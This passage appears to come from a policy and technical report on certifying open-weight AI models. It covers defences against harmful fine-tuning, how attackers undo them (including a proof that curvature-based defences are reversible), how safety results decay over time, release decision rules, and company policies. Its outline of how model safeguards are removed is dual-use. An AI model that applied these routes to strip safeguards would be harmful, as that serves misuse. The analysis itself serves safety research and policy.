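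By 2026 researchers were testing defences for unstable results. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defence, BECON, under two attacks in which RepNoise had originally done better. On the first attack, RepNoise's harmful score, where lower is better, was 16 with one seed but 44 and 37 with two others, while BECON scored between 25 and 27 each time. Testing only the first seed would have wrongly favoured RepNoise. On the second attack both averaged about 33, but RepNoise ranged from 10 to 46 while BECON varied little. Steady results are a better basis for a certificate, although neither defence's average was near zero.

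Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They fine-tuned protected models at several settings until accuracy on WMDP biology passed 60 per cent. The table shows the lowest average number of steps this took at any setting. ELM and RMU are unlearning methods.

| Model | Accuracy at the start | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
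| Llama 3.1 8B, unprotected | 48% | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strict filter | 41% | 126 |

TAR was still at 31 per cent after 510 steps at the gentlest setting, so a tester who stopped there would have called it durable.

The filtered model lasted longest, but its 126 steps are far fewer than 10,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues had removed the guessable questions and used a different scoring format and other training settings. Starting scores also differ between studies. Unprotected Llama 3 8B got 70 per cent in Che and colleagues' test, while the closely related version here got 48 per cent. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a fixed property of the filtered model. A developer who wanted to cite that figure in a certificate would need to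 show that it holds in other people's tests.

Other attacks bypass this measure. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used no fine-tuning but still got models protected by TAR or by SEAM, a later defence, to answer harmful requests in 16 to 96 per cent of cases. SEAM is meant to ruin a model's general ability if anyone trains it towards harm, so it doesn't protect against attacks that involve no training. These versions of the defences were built to keep models refusing harmful requests, and the underlying knowledge remained in the weights.

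Distillation could combine the two strategies. A developer would train a new model to imitate an old one, but only on permitted subjects. The new model starts without the old model's weights, so there is less hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues describe a proof of concept by Lee and others (2025) that reached conclusions similar to their own. It tested distilled models of at most 500 million parameters against no more than 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about releasing a large model. The developer also has to pay to train a second model.

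Developers could also keep the dangerous knowledge separate from the start. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues propose that the provider train a filtered model, store the sensitive material in a database, and connect the two only for trusted users. A developer could in principle publish the filtered weights and give only approved researchers access to the database. But the open-book experiment shows the weakness of this approach, because anyone who can assemble a similar database can connect it to the published model themselves.

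### A theoretical limit on slowing an attacker down

Rosati and colleagues also offer an explanation for why these defences keep failing, based on how fine-tuning works. Training measures the model's error and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces it. If the error changes sharply with small movements of the weights, each adjustment has to be tiny or the model breaks. For smooth, bowl-shaped problems, the best method of this general kind reaches its goal after about

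k = √(2L d² / ε) − 1

steps. Here L measures how sharply the error can curve, d is the distance from the starting weights to the target, and ε is the remaining error the trainer will accept. Real models are not bowl-shaped, but for them too the bound on the number of steps rises with L.

A defender has little control over d, because a pretrained model is usually close to the weights that a new task needs. It is also hard to trap the training in a bad spot, because such spots are rare and hard to find. The remaining option is to increase L. Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by about 100.

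Rosati and colleagues built a defence, SpecDef, that does this directly. It rewrites some of the weights so that the model gives the same answers as before but its loss surface curves far more sharply. The change takes less than 15 seconds for the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss and barely reduces ordinary performance. At strong enough settings, standard fine-tuning wrecked the model before it could relearn anything.

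They then proved that an informed attacker can undo it. Suppose the defence leaves the most strongly amplified part of the weights with a factor of a. An attacker who is willing to work with a model g times as large can reduce that factor to

a^(1/g).

If a is 100 million, an attacker with a model twice as large reduces it to 10,000, and one with a model four times as large reduces it to 100. The resources the attacker needs grow in proportion to g, while the defender has to square a to cancel out a doubling of the model. In experiments on simple versions of the defence, the resources needed followed this pattern, though on Llama 3.1 8B the researchers had enough computing power to demonstrate it on only one layer.

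The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded, that the attacker understands the defence, and that the parts of the network other than the weights do not amplify signals much, which Rosati and colleagues argue is true of standard designs. It excludes attackers who have the resources to build or distil a model themselves, since no such defence would stop them.

Most importantly, the result covers only defences that work by slowing training. Rosati and colleagues think this includes any method that tries to maximise the time harmful training takes, and they conclude that progress will need a different kind of approach. They count training steps and assume the training data is available. Filtering out a subject whose literature is scarce creates a further obstacle that the theorem doesn't address, because a faster training method doesn't help someone who can't find the data.

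### What a defence buys at each budget

Write M′ for the protected version of a model M, and F for the full cost of restoring what the protection removed, including data, failed runs and staff. Someone with a budget B larger than F can spend F to get back something like M, then use the rest to improve it. So, roughly,

C(M′, B) ≥ C(M, B − F).

Below F, a good defence can be effective. A person with a few hundred dollars and no biological training may never recover the missing knowledge, and a hospital that adapts the model for its own records won't recover it by accident. Users like these are the most common for an open model. Rosati and colleagues make a similar distinction. They recommend slowing training to protect against accidents but doubt its value against determined attackers.

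The defence hardly matters when the attacker's budget is far above F. For a well-filtered subject, F might be $50,000, a guess in line with O'Brien and colleagues' estimate for data. An attacker with $60,000 would spend most of it overcoming the filter. The attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss has at least $1 million and would spend 5 per cent or less. If B is $1 million, C(M′, B) is almost the same as C(M, $950,000).

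For most methods that alter a finished model, the computing part of F has so far been tens or hundreds of training steps, or a few repeated runs. Filtering works better where replacement text is expensive, but for Evo 2 the computing cost less than $60 and the data was free. To count such a defence towards a claim of safety within a budget, a developer therefore has to estimate F for its own model and show, by fine-tuning the protected version, that C(M′, B) stays below the threshold at its stated budget B.

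## Why a pre-release result weakens with time

A developer tests a model with the methods, tools and prices available at the time, but people can go on using the weights for years. Cₜ(M, B) is the worst-case score C(M, B) t years after release. A pre-release test can at best show that C₀(M, B) < T. Once someone publishes a better method, anyone can use it, so Cₜ tends to rise even though the weights stay the same.

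### Better tools and agent software

Some improvements need little or no further training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for getting more out of a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, or running it inside software that splits a task into steps. Different papers had measured these gains on different tests, so the team converted them to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model of the same family would need compute C′ to reach that score without it. Then

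CEG = C′ / C.

In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a copy trained to check solutions picked the best one. The pair outperformed a 175-billion-parameter version that had no checker and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was more than 26. Training the checker took about 0.05 per cent of the compute used in the original training run, although each answer then took some 200 times as much compute to produce.

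Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5 and some were above 20. When a technique required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Agent software often requires no fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 running inside an agent program called LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on a programming test, although training GPT-4 had probably taken ten times as much compute. Such a program raises Cₜ(M, 0), the score available without altering the model, so even the claim that a model is safe as released can stop being true.

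The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. A high CEG may also mean only that extra training barely helps on that test. Gains can also be limited to some tasks. Toolformer, a small model taught to use several tools, did better at mathematics than a model trained with 20 times the compute, but it improved little at translation despite having a translator. Davidson and colleagues also expect diminishing returns when people combine several techniques.

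Some evidence suggests that the gains from modest extra effort run out. METR (2024) built agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how much such effort would improve performance. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary of the results, OpenAI's post-training had raised agent performance by 26 percentage points, while METR's changes to prompts and tools brought smaller gains that were not statistically significant. This suggests that outsiders can add less to a well-tuned model using methods available at the time, but it is weaker evidence about methods that nobody has invented yet.

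### More computation at the time of use

A model can also do better if it is allowed to work longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the usual limits on how many tokens a model may process per attempt and let it submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over the usual limit for six closed models.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
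|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The software gains were small partly because the limits were already generous.

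Cybersecurity is the more worrying case. AISI tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the test did not measure their full ability. Newer models generally achieved more with large limits, so a test with a fixed limit may underestimate them by more than it underestimated older ones.

Feedback on whether answers were correct helped models on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 9.3 points without this feedback and 25.2 points with it. Someone attacking a private copy of a program gets similar feedback, because the attack either works or fails.

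A developer could allow more computation in its tests from the start, but an amount that seems extravagant at release may soon be affordable. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of this decline comes from newer, more efficient models, so the price of running one old model falls more slowly.

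### Retrieval, new methods and stronger teachers

Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and passes relevant text to the model, so it can supply facts that a filtered model lacks. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, researchers added retrieval to small models using less than 3.3 per cent of the original training compute. A model with 172 million parameters then predicted words in Wikipedia text better than one with 7.5 billion, but retrieval barely helped on two other datasets.

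A filtered model therefore becomes easier to exploit as other people gather the missing material. Assembling a good collection may be expensive, but once someone publishes it, others can get it almost for free.

New training methods are harder to anticipate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an August 2025 finding that, at least on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Developers can add this kind of reasoning to an existing base model, as DeepSeek did with R1. A company that released a base model in 2023 could hardly have included the method in its tests.

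After a model's release, stronger models also appear that can be used to train it. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fine-tuning took about 2.5 per cent of its original training compute, and Orca then roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests, for a CEG of about 10. That figure is uncertain because OpenAI had not published the compute behind ChatGPT. Davidson and colleagues note that distillation can't improve the largest existing models, since it needs a better model to learn from. This protection is temporary for an open-weight model, because even one that is the best in the world at release may have several stronger models to learn from a year later.

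### What $1 million buys two years later

Suppose a developer shows that its model stays below the danger threshold against an attacker with $1 million for computing. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, then after t years the same money does the work of

$1 million × gᵗ

at the efficiency of the original test.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate this rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They then used families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, to estimate how much of the improvement over time came from extra compute, and attributed the rest to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, but the estimates across the three families range from 1 to 50.

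A rate of 3 is their figure for the Llama 2 family when the data include distilled models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an older Epoch AI estimate that the compute required halves about every eight months, which is close to the same rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What $1 million buys after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | $1 million | $1 million |
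| 3 | $3 million | $9 million |
| 6 | $6 million | $36 million |
| 50 | $50 million | $2.5 billion |

Other estimates are higher than 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how fast compute requirements fall for an existing level of capability. Despite the title, its author expects a rate of about 20 over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. That range is too wide to calculate from the formula when a pre-release result will expire.

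These rates may also be wrong for fine-tuning. Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train models from scratch, where developers can use better designs and better pretraining data. Someone who modifies an old release has to keep most of its design and the results of its original pretraining, so only some of the advances help.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from a new method as varying with the amount of compute, because some innovations help large training runs more than small ones. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. A rate measured on large pretraining runs could therefore be too high for a fine-tuning run that uses a thousandth of the compute.

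The formula also covers only computing. If an attacker has $1 million but spends $600,000 of it on specialists and data, only the $400,000 left for computing becomes more effective over time. At a rate of 3, that $400,000 achieves after two years what $3.6 million would have achieved at the start, while the specialists cost as much as before.

There are also reasons to expect a result to age faster. Cheaper processors would add to any gain from better methods, and fine-tuning methods may improve faster than pretraining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a "purported" gain of 3 times a year from post-training techniques, on top of other progress, though the word "purported" suggests limited confidence in the figure. Repeating an old test would be a better guide to how fast results age, for example by fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm with the 2025 budget and a later year's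 methods.

### When one party builds on another's work

A modification budget describes the resources one attacker uses, but that attacker may start from a version that someone else has already modified, not the model the developer tested. METR notes that the gpt-oss threat model does not cover, for example, a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights. The start-up might have no harmful purpose and only want a model that is better at planning experiments.

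Suppose the start-up spends B₁ to turn M into M₁, and someone else then spends B₂ on M₁. The second person can reach C(M₁, B₂), which may be far higher than C(M, B₂). If B₁ is $5 million and B₂ is $1,000, the second person spends $1,000 and has a model that took $5,001,000 of modification. A certificate for M that covers budgets up to $1 million does not apply to M₁, even though the second person's budget is well under that limit.

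No single group has to be rich, either. Ten groups that each spend $300,000 and publish their results could put $3 million of work into a model without any of them exceeding a $1 million limit. They would waste some of it by duplicating work or undoing earlier gains, but a popular model attracts many more than ten groups.

Tse and colleagues describe how this changes who can misuse a model. They distinguish ordinary users, who don't modify weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional engineering teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. If a professional team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download and run it. Added abilities can spread the same way. If a company trained a base model as heavily as Cursor did for Composer 2 and published the weights, others could use the improved model without repeating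 the training.

A developer could certify a model against the total that everyone might spend on it over its lifetime, but would have to guess that total before release. Alternatively, whoever publishes a substantially retrained model could test it again. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after material changes to a model's training data, post-training methods, or use of tools. For a derivative, someone other than the original developer would have to run them.

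### Setting a margin for later gains

One way to allow for all this is to set the release limit below the danger threshold. If G(h) is the gain in score that the developer expects over a period h, and m is the score after malicious fine-tuning, the rule is to release only if

m < T − G(h).

Suppose the threshold is 50 tasks out of 100, and each tenfold increase in the effective budget lets the model solve 10 more. If efficiency triples every year, the effective budget grows ninefold in two years, which adds about 10 tasks, so the limit at release is about 40. Over five years the budget grows 243-fold, and the limit falls to 26. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the limits are about 34 for two years and 11 for five. A developer would also need a separate allowance for any capability its own fine-tuning failed to bring out.

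Developers of closed models already use margins like this. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and met a capability threshold if it passed half the tasks. METR's example testing protocol adds a margin for improvements that the developer might make before the next round of tests, or that outsiders might make, particularly if they steal the weights.

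For a closed model, the period h can be short because the developer can test again after a few months and restrict access if the margin is gone. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer who monitors use and blocks risky applications may need less of a margin. After an open release, the developer can no longer restrict access, monitor use or block applications. It can still repeat the test, but a bad result would serve only as a warning.

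So h has no natural end. Any fixed period is a guess at how long people will find the model worth modifying, and a long enough period reduces the release limit to zero. In the example above, at 6 times a year, a period of less than six and a half years is enough to do this, and a developer following the rule could then release nothing.

### Why an old model's added risk may shrink

That conclusion is too strict if the aim is to limit added harm, because better methods make an old model cheaper to replace as well as easier to improve. Having the old weights therefore saves an attacker much less as time passes. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the cost of training gpt-oss-120b, estimated earlier at $4.2 million, falls to about $470,000 after two years. If it improves sixfold each year, the cost falls to less than $120,000.

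Open-weight models are only months behind the closed frontier, so a two-year-old release is unlikely to be an attacker's best starting point. Most attackers would download something newer. As a model ages, the claim that it adds little to what people can already get may therefore get stronger, even as the claim that it is safe within a given budget gets weaker.

Defences can improve too. Tse and colleagues say a risk threshold should depend partly on "societal resilience", meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. They mention AI-assisted detection of cyberattacks and mandatory screening of DNA orders. A model that is too dangerous to release one year could be acceptable later, once such measures are in place. Open weights can help defenders prepare, but Tse and colleagues say the net effect depends on whether defences improve faster than open models and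 attackers' access to them.

Old models won't always become irrelevant, however. Newer ones may need more hardware than an attacker has. If later developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data, an older unfiltered model could remain the best starting point for biological misuse even after newer models are better at everything else. And when the newer model is also openly released, the old one adds less risk only because the new one has already raised it. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable compared with the last.

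## How developers decide: thresholds, comparisons and staged release

An estimate of worst-case capability doesn't tell a developer whether to release a model. The developer also needs a decision rule, and the published cases rely on two. The absolute rule is to release only if the worst case stays under the danger threshold, less any margin for later gains:

C(M, B) < T.

The comparative rule is to release if the model adds little to M′, the best alternative people already have:

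C(M, B) − C(M′, B) ≤ d,

where d is the largest increase the developer will accept. Tse and colleagues draw here on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). If a model only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, they reason, releasing it adds very little risk.

### When the rules disagree

Suppose T is 50 tasks out of 100 and d is 5. A model that scores 30 when the best existing open model scores 10 passes the absolute rule and fails the comparative one. A model that scores 56 when the best existing one scores 55 does the opposite.

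The absolute rule blocks the model that scores 56, even though an attacker could download a nearly equivalent one. If T is set correctly, nobody can do serious harm with the model that scores 30, but the comparative rule blocks it anyway. A developer unsure where to set T might still want to be cautious about a 20-point jump.

Requiring a model to pass both rules is stricter than using either alone, and accepting a pass on either is looser. A developer that says it considered both rules hasn't explained what it would do with a model that passes only one.

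### How OpenAI and Thinking Machines decided

OpenAI judged that gpt-oss passed both tests because, after malicious fine-tuning, the model stayed below the High level and scored close to existing open models. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave the comparison more weight than in earlier releases because the company can do so little once the weights are public. They add that developers should also consider absolute risk when releasing open models. This suggests that OpenAI would not release a dangerous model merely because rivals had already released similar ones, though it did not have to make that choice with gpt-oss.

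OpenAI made a rough comparison with closed models, using o3 with its refusals removed to represent what attackers could get from them. Wallace and colleagues call this an upper bound. Few attackers could get o3's full ability past its safeguards, so treating it as M′ would understate a new open model's contribution. The comparisons with other open models are more useful here.

Wallace and colleagues also concede that they compared only test scores, although models may differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune and how often they make things up. For example, if two models score 55 but one needs 64 processors and the other runs on a laptop, releasing the second gives many more people the same ability, but subtracting one score from the other shows no increase.

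Thinking Machines considered such differences for Inkling, including its ability to handle images and audio and how easily people could customise it. But because Inkling was not among the most capable models, the company mainly applied the comparative rule, asking whether release would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It concluded that this was unlikely, partly because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas, and defenders were already dealing with them.

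Thinking Machines says a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". However, it doesn't specify a score above which it would have withheld Inkling. It plans to publish stop conditions later.

### Ten small steps

Wallace and colleagues themselves state the main objection to the comparative rule, which is that a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump. For example, if the best open model scores 25 and each of the next ten releases scores 3 points more than the last, the tenth will score 55.

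| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | | |
| 1 | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 31 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 3 | 24 |
| 9 | 52 | 3 | 27 |
| 10 | 55 | 3 | 30 |

With d at 5, the comparative rule allows all ten models, while the absolute rule, with T at 50, blocks the ninth. This could happen without any developer acting recklessly, because ten companies could each release one model and truthfully say that it added little.

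A step of 3 points, roughly the fine-tuned gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek-R1 on SecureBio's tests, is also hard to detect. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a developer might honestly report no measurable increase.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If every release had to stay within 5 points of the original 25, the first would pass and the second would fail. This amounts to an absolute threshold of 30, but updating the baseline would let capability creep upwards.

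Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. This would help, but the trend depends on what everyone releases, so each developer controls only part of it.

### What withholding one model achieves

The usual reply is that withholding a model achieves little if others have released an equally capable one. The Next Web applied this argument to the 2026 dispute over open weights, saying that restricting one kind of model leaves the capability available to anyone who ignores the restriction. It pointed out that Anthropic had argued much the same in June, after an export-control order led the company to switch off two of its closed models worldwide. Anthropic called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the capability that prompted it.

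This is often correct for a single decision. In the table, a developer who withholds the tenth model leaves attackers with one that scores 52 instead of 55. If another company has already released a model that scores 55, withholding achieves even less.

The same reasoning also applies to the benefits of release. A model that gives attackers almost nothing new probably gives defenders and researchers almost nothing new either, unless it is cheaper, easier to run or available on better terms. A developer that counts only the added risk should treat the benefits the same way.

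The reply also fails for the first developer to reach a new capability level, because no equal model exists yet. A closed model isn't an equal either if its safeguards keep most attackers from using the capability in question. Comparing scores on release day also doesn't account for how a release can speed up the next one, because other developers can train on the model's outputs or, as Cursor did with Kimi, continue training its weights.

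If all ten developers accept the reply, all ten models are released. If they had agreed on a threshold of 50 and kept to it, the series would have ended at 49. So the reply gives a single company good reason to doubt that acting alone will help, but it is a weak argument against a limit that applies to everyone.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues try to adapt ordinary risk management to open weights. Their framework judges a release on four dimensions:

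- The deployment environment covers where and under what oversight people will use the model.
- The threat source covers who or what could cause harm, from criminals to careless users and faults in the model.
- The enabling capability is what the model makes possible, including what a well-resourced actor could get from it by fine-tuning.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

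A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge this as a whole instead of setting a separate test for each dimension.

They also want a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because filters, monitoring and account bans reduce the risk from closed models.

It is unclear how much lower the threshold should be if the developer has already fine-tuned the model for harm before testing it. When the model is tested as released, a lower threshold leaves room for what fine-tuning might add. When it is tested after malicious fine-tuning, the score already includes some of that increase, so the argument for a lower threshold depends more on the number of possible attackers and the lack of monitoring.

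The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What it means | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions with refusals removed or trained for harm | Release the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted researchers or particular uses |
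| Red | The model crosses a red line for some kind of harm | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

The green zone is demanding because it covers modified versions as well as the original. The yellow zone is harder to use, because most measures that make a closed model's risk tolerable depend on controlling access, which developers can't do once the weights are released. Before fully releasing a yellow model, developers therefore need some reason to think it has become green. Better defences in the outside world could be such a reason, but stronger refusals would hardly count.

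The framework gives no numbers for how much lower the open-weight threshold should be, what modification budget to assume, how to weigh the four dimensions or how much added risk counts as small. For the red lines it refers readers to a companion document from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Two careful developers could put the same model in different zones, and Tse and colleagues expect different organisations to reach different conclusions.

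The framework's threshold depends on the resilience of the society that receives the model, but anyone in the world can download the weights. A developer in a country that screens DNA orders would also be releasing the model to countries that don't.

The framework uses the comparative rule mainly to decide how much testing a model needs. A model stronger than the closed frontier gets the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below it needs only a simplified evaluation. This saves effort now, but as the frontier advances, a model well below it in two years may be more dangerous than today's best. A fixed capability level would be a safer trigger for full testing.

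### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by practising in controlled environments, and it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, report that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through its own servers. It published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the weights came with an MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use.

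Z.ai argued on X that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes the statement and reports that Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

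The main benefit of such a delay is that defenders can look for flaws before attackers have the same tool. Two weeks is a short time for that, because software makers have to check each report, write a fix and get it to users. The fix itself can also help an attacker, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox later showed.

Any extra refusal training would have had less lasting value. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai, whose restrictions were temporary, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register for their most capable cyber models.

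Z.ai also announced the length of the delay in advance. A two-week evaluation can hold back a release only if a bad result would extend the delay, and Tse and colleagues don't say what result would have extended it. The delay was still better than publishing everything on the first day, because Z.ai could have changed its mind during those two weeks.

Thinking Machines proposes a more gradual release, in which a developer could first give a limited group access through its own servers, then open monitored access to everyone, and release the weights last. Before releasing the weights, the developer could also let customers fine-tune the model on those servers, a service Thinking Machines already sells as Tinker. Hosted fine-tuning can remove refusals too, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5, but the provider can watch for misuse and cut off access.

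The company doesn't yet say what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. The monitored stages also show only how people behave when the developer can see and ban them, and someone planning serious harm has good reason to wait until the weights are released.

### What company policies commit to

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, April 2026) contains unusually specific commitments. If Meta considers releasing a frontier model openly, it commits to training the model in the dangerous subject to try to find the upper limit of its ability. It also commits to assuming that attackers can train the model further.

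The policy sets a numerical threshold for cybersecurity. Meta starts with simple hacking exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent of the exercises in every category, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower". Otherwise Meta provisionally rates the model High and won't deploy it before running harder tests. Meta might then confirm the High rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms. For an open release, the same process also applies to the fine-tuned model.

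The new version lowered the threshold for a High rating and relaxed the consequence. Previously, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to be rated High, and the consequence was "Do not release". Now it only has to "substantially contribute" to one, and Meta may deploy it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

The softer consequence should make little difference for open weights, because few safeguards survive much further training. But Meta's example of acceptable evidence in biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80 per cent of the time on one test, and 40 per cent under typical attacks. Those figures are of little use for judging an open model whose refusals somebody can remove in minutes. The policy doesn't specify what evidence would be enough for a High-rated model with open weights.

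Meta's baseline is also inconsistent. Meta counts only "net new" catastrophes, which people couldn't cause using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Earlier open models don't raise that baseline, so the rule still counts risk that builds up in small steps across releases. But in Meta's definition of uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, the comparison group has access to existing AI models. As those models improve, the measured uplift from each new one will tend to shrink.

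Before the first releases, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to be sure its open models wouldn't "add new levels of safety risk", which sounds like the comparative rule. Meta has since released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, and says it assessed the model for open release under the framework, according to Verdict. In August it announced plans to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which would be a much harder test of the policy because the model is, according to Fortune (2026), Meta's most advanced on the market.

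OpenAI published more than Meta about how it ran such tests, in its case on gpt-oss, but it kept its biology thresholds private. Meta has published its cyber cut-offs in advance. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues, even small open models may reach the High level. OpenAI would then need new methods to keep releasing models safely, such as ways to stop users training them for certain tasks.

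Google has made less specific statements about its open-weight Gemma models. Its reply to the Financial Times, described earlier, doesn't show which decision rule it follows.

### The dispute of July 2026

The argument became public after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and after reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against restricting open weights. It had 25 signatories that day, according to Lichtenberg (2026), and 77 when Anthropic replied three days later, according to PPC Land. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

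The letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) says that open models let universities and small companies build on advanced AI without training it themselves. It says they also increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Tse and colleagues add that open models benefit people whom large companies may neglect, such as speakers of less common languages and users without reliable internet access.

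The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control and can't easily trace modified versions. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that these can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

There is good evidence for part of this. Thinking Machines notes that researchers who studied open weights directly learned how shallow refusal training is. The winning team in a US government competition to find and fix software flaws used a model it had fine-tuned for the job.

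Hugging Face's use of open models to investigate a breach of its systems is the most direct example. CBS News reported that the closed models whose safeguards had got in the way included Claude Opus and Fable. A programme that gave trusted defenders less restricted closed models could have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face had already joined it. With open weights, Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission during the emergency. The case supports giving defenders capable models quickly, though it doesn't show that every such model should be public.

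Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent company not to sign. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Amodei wrote that barring US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate businesses are not the likely attackers. He proposed mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models, with exemptions for less capable ones.

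He disagreed mainly with the letter's claims that openness helps people develop safeguards and helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might let someone make a dangerous virus quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones, and many other signatories host or build on them. Neither side wants a ban, so their positions are closer than the publicity suggested. OpenAI signed the letter, but its president, Greg Brockman, also published a warning about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available. The warning came three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

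The most important disagreement for a release decision is over when to act. The letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants tests before release. A company can restrict a closed model once evidence of harm appears, but it can't recall open weights, so the case for testing before release is much stronger for open weights.

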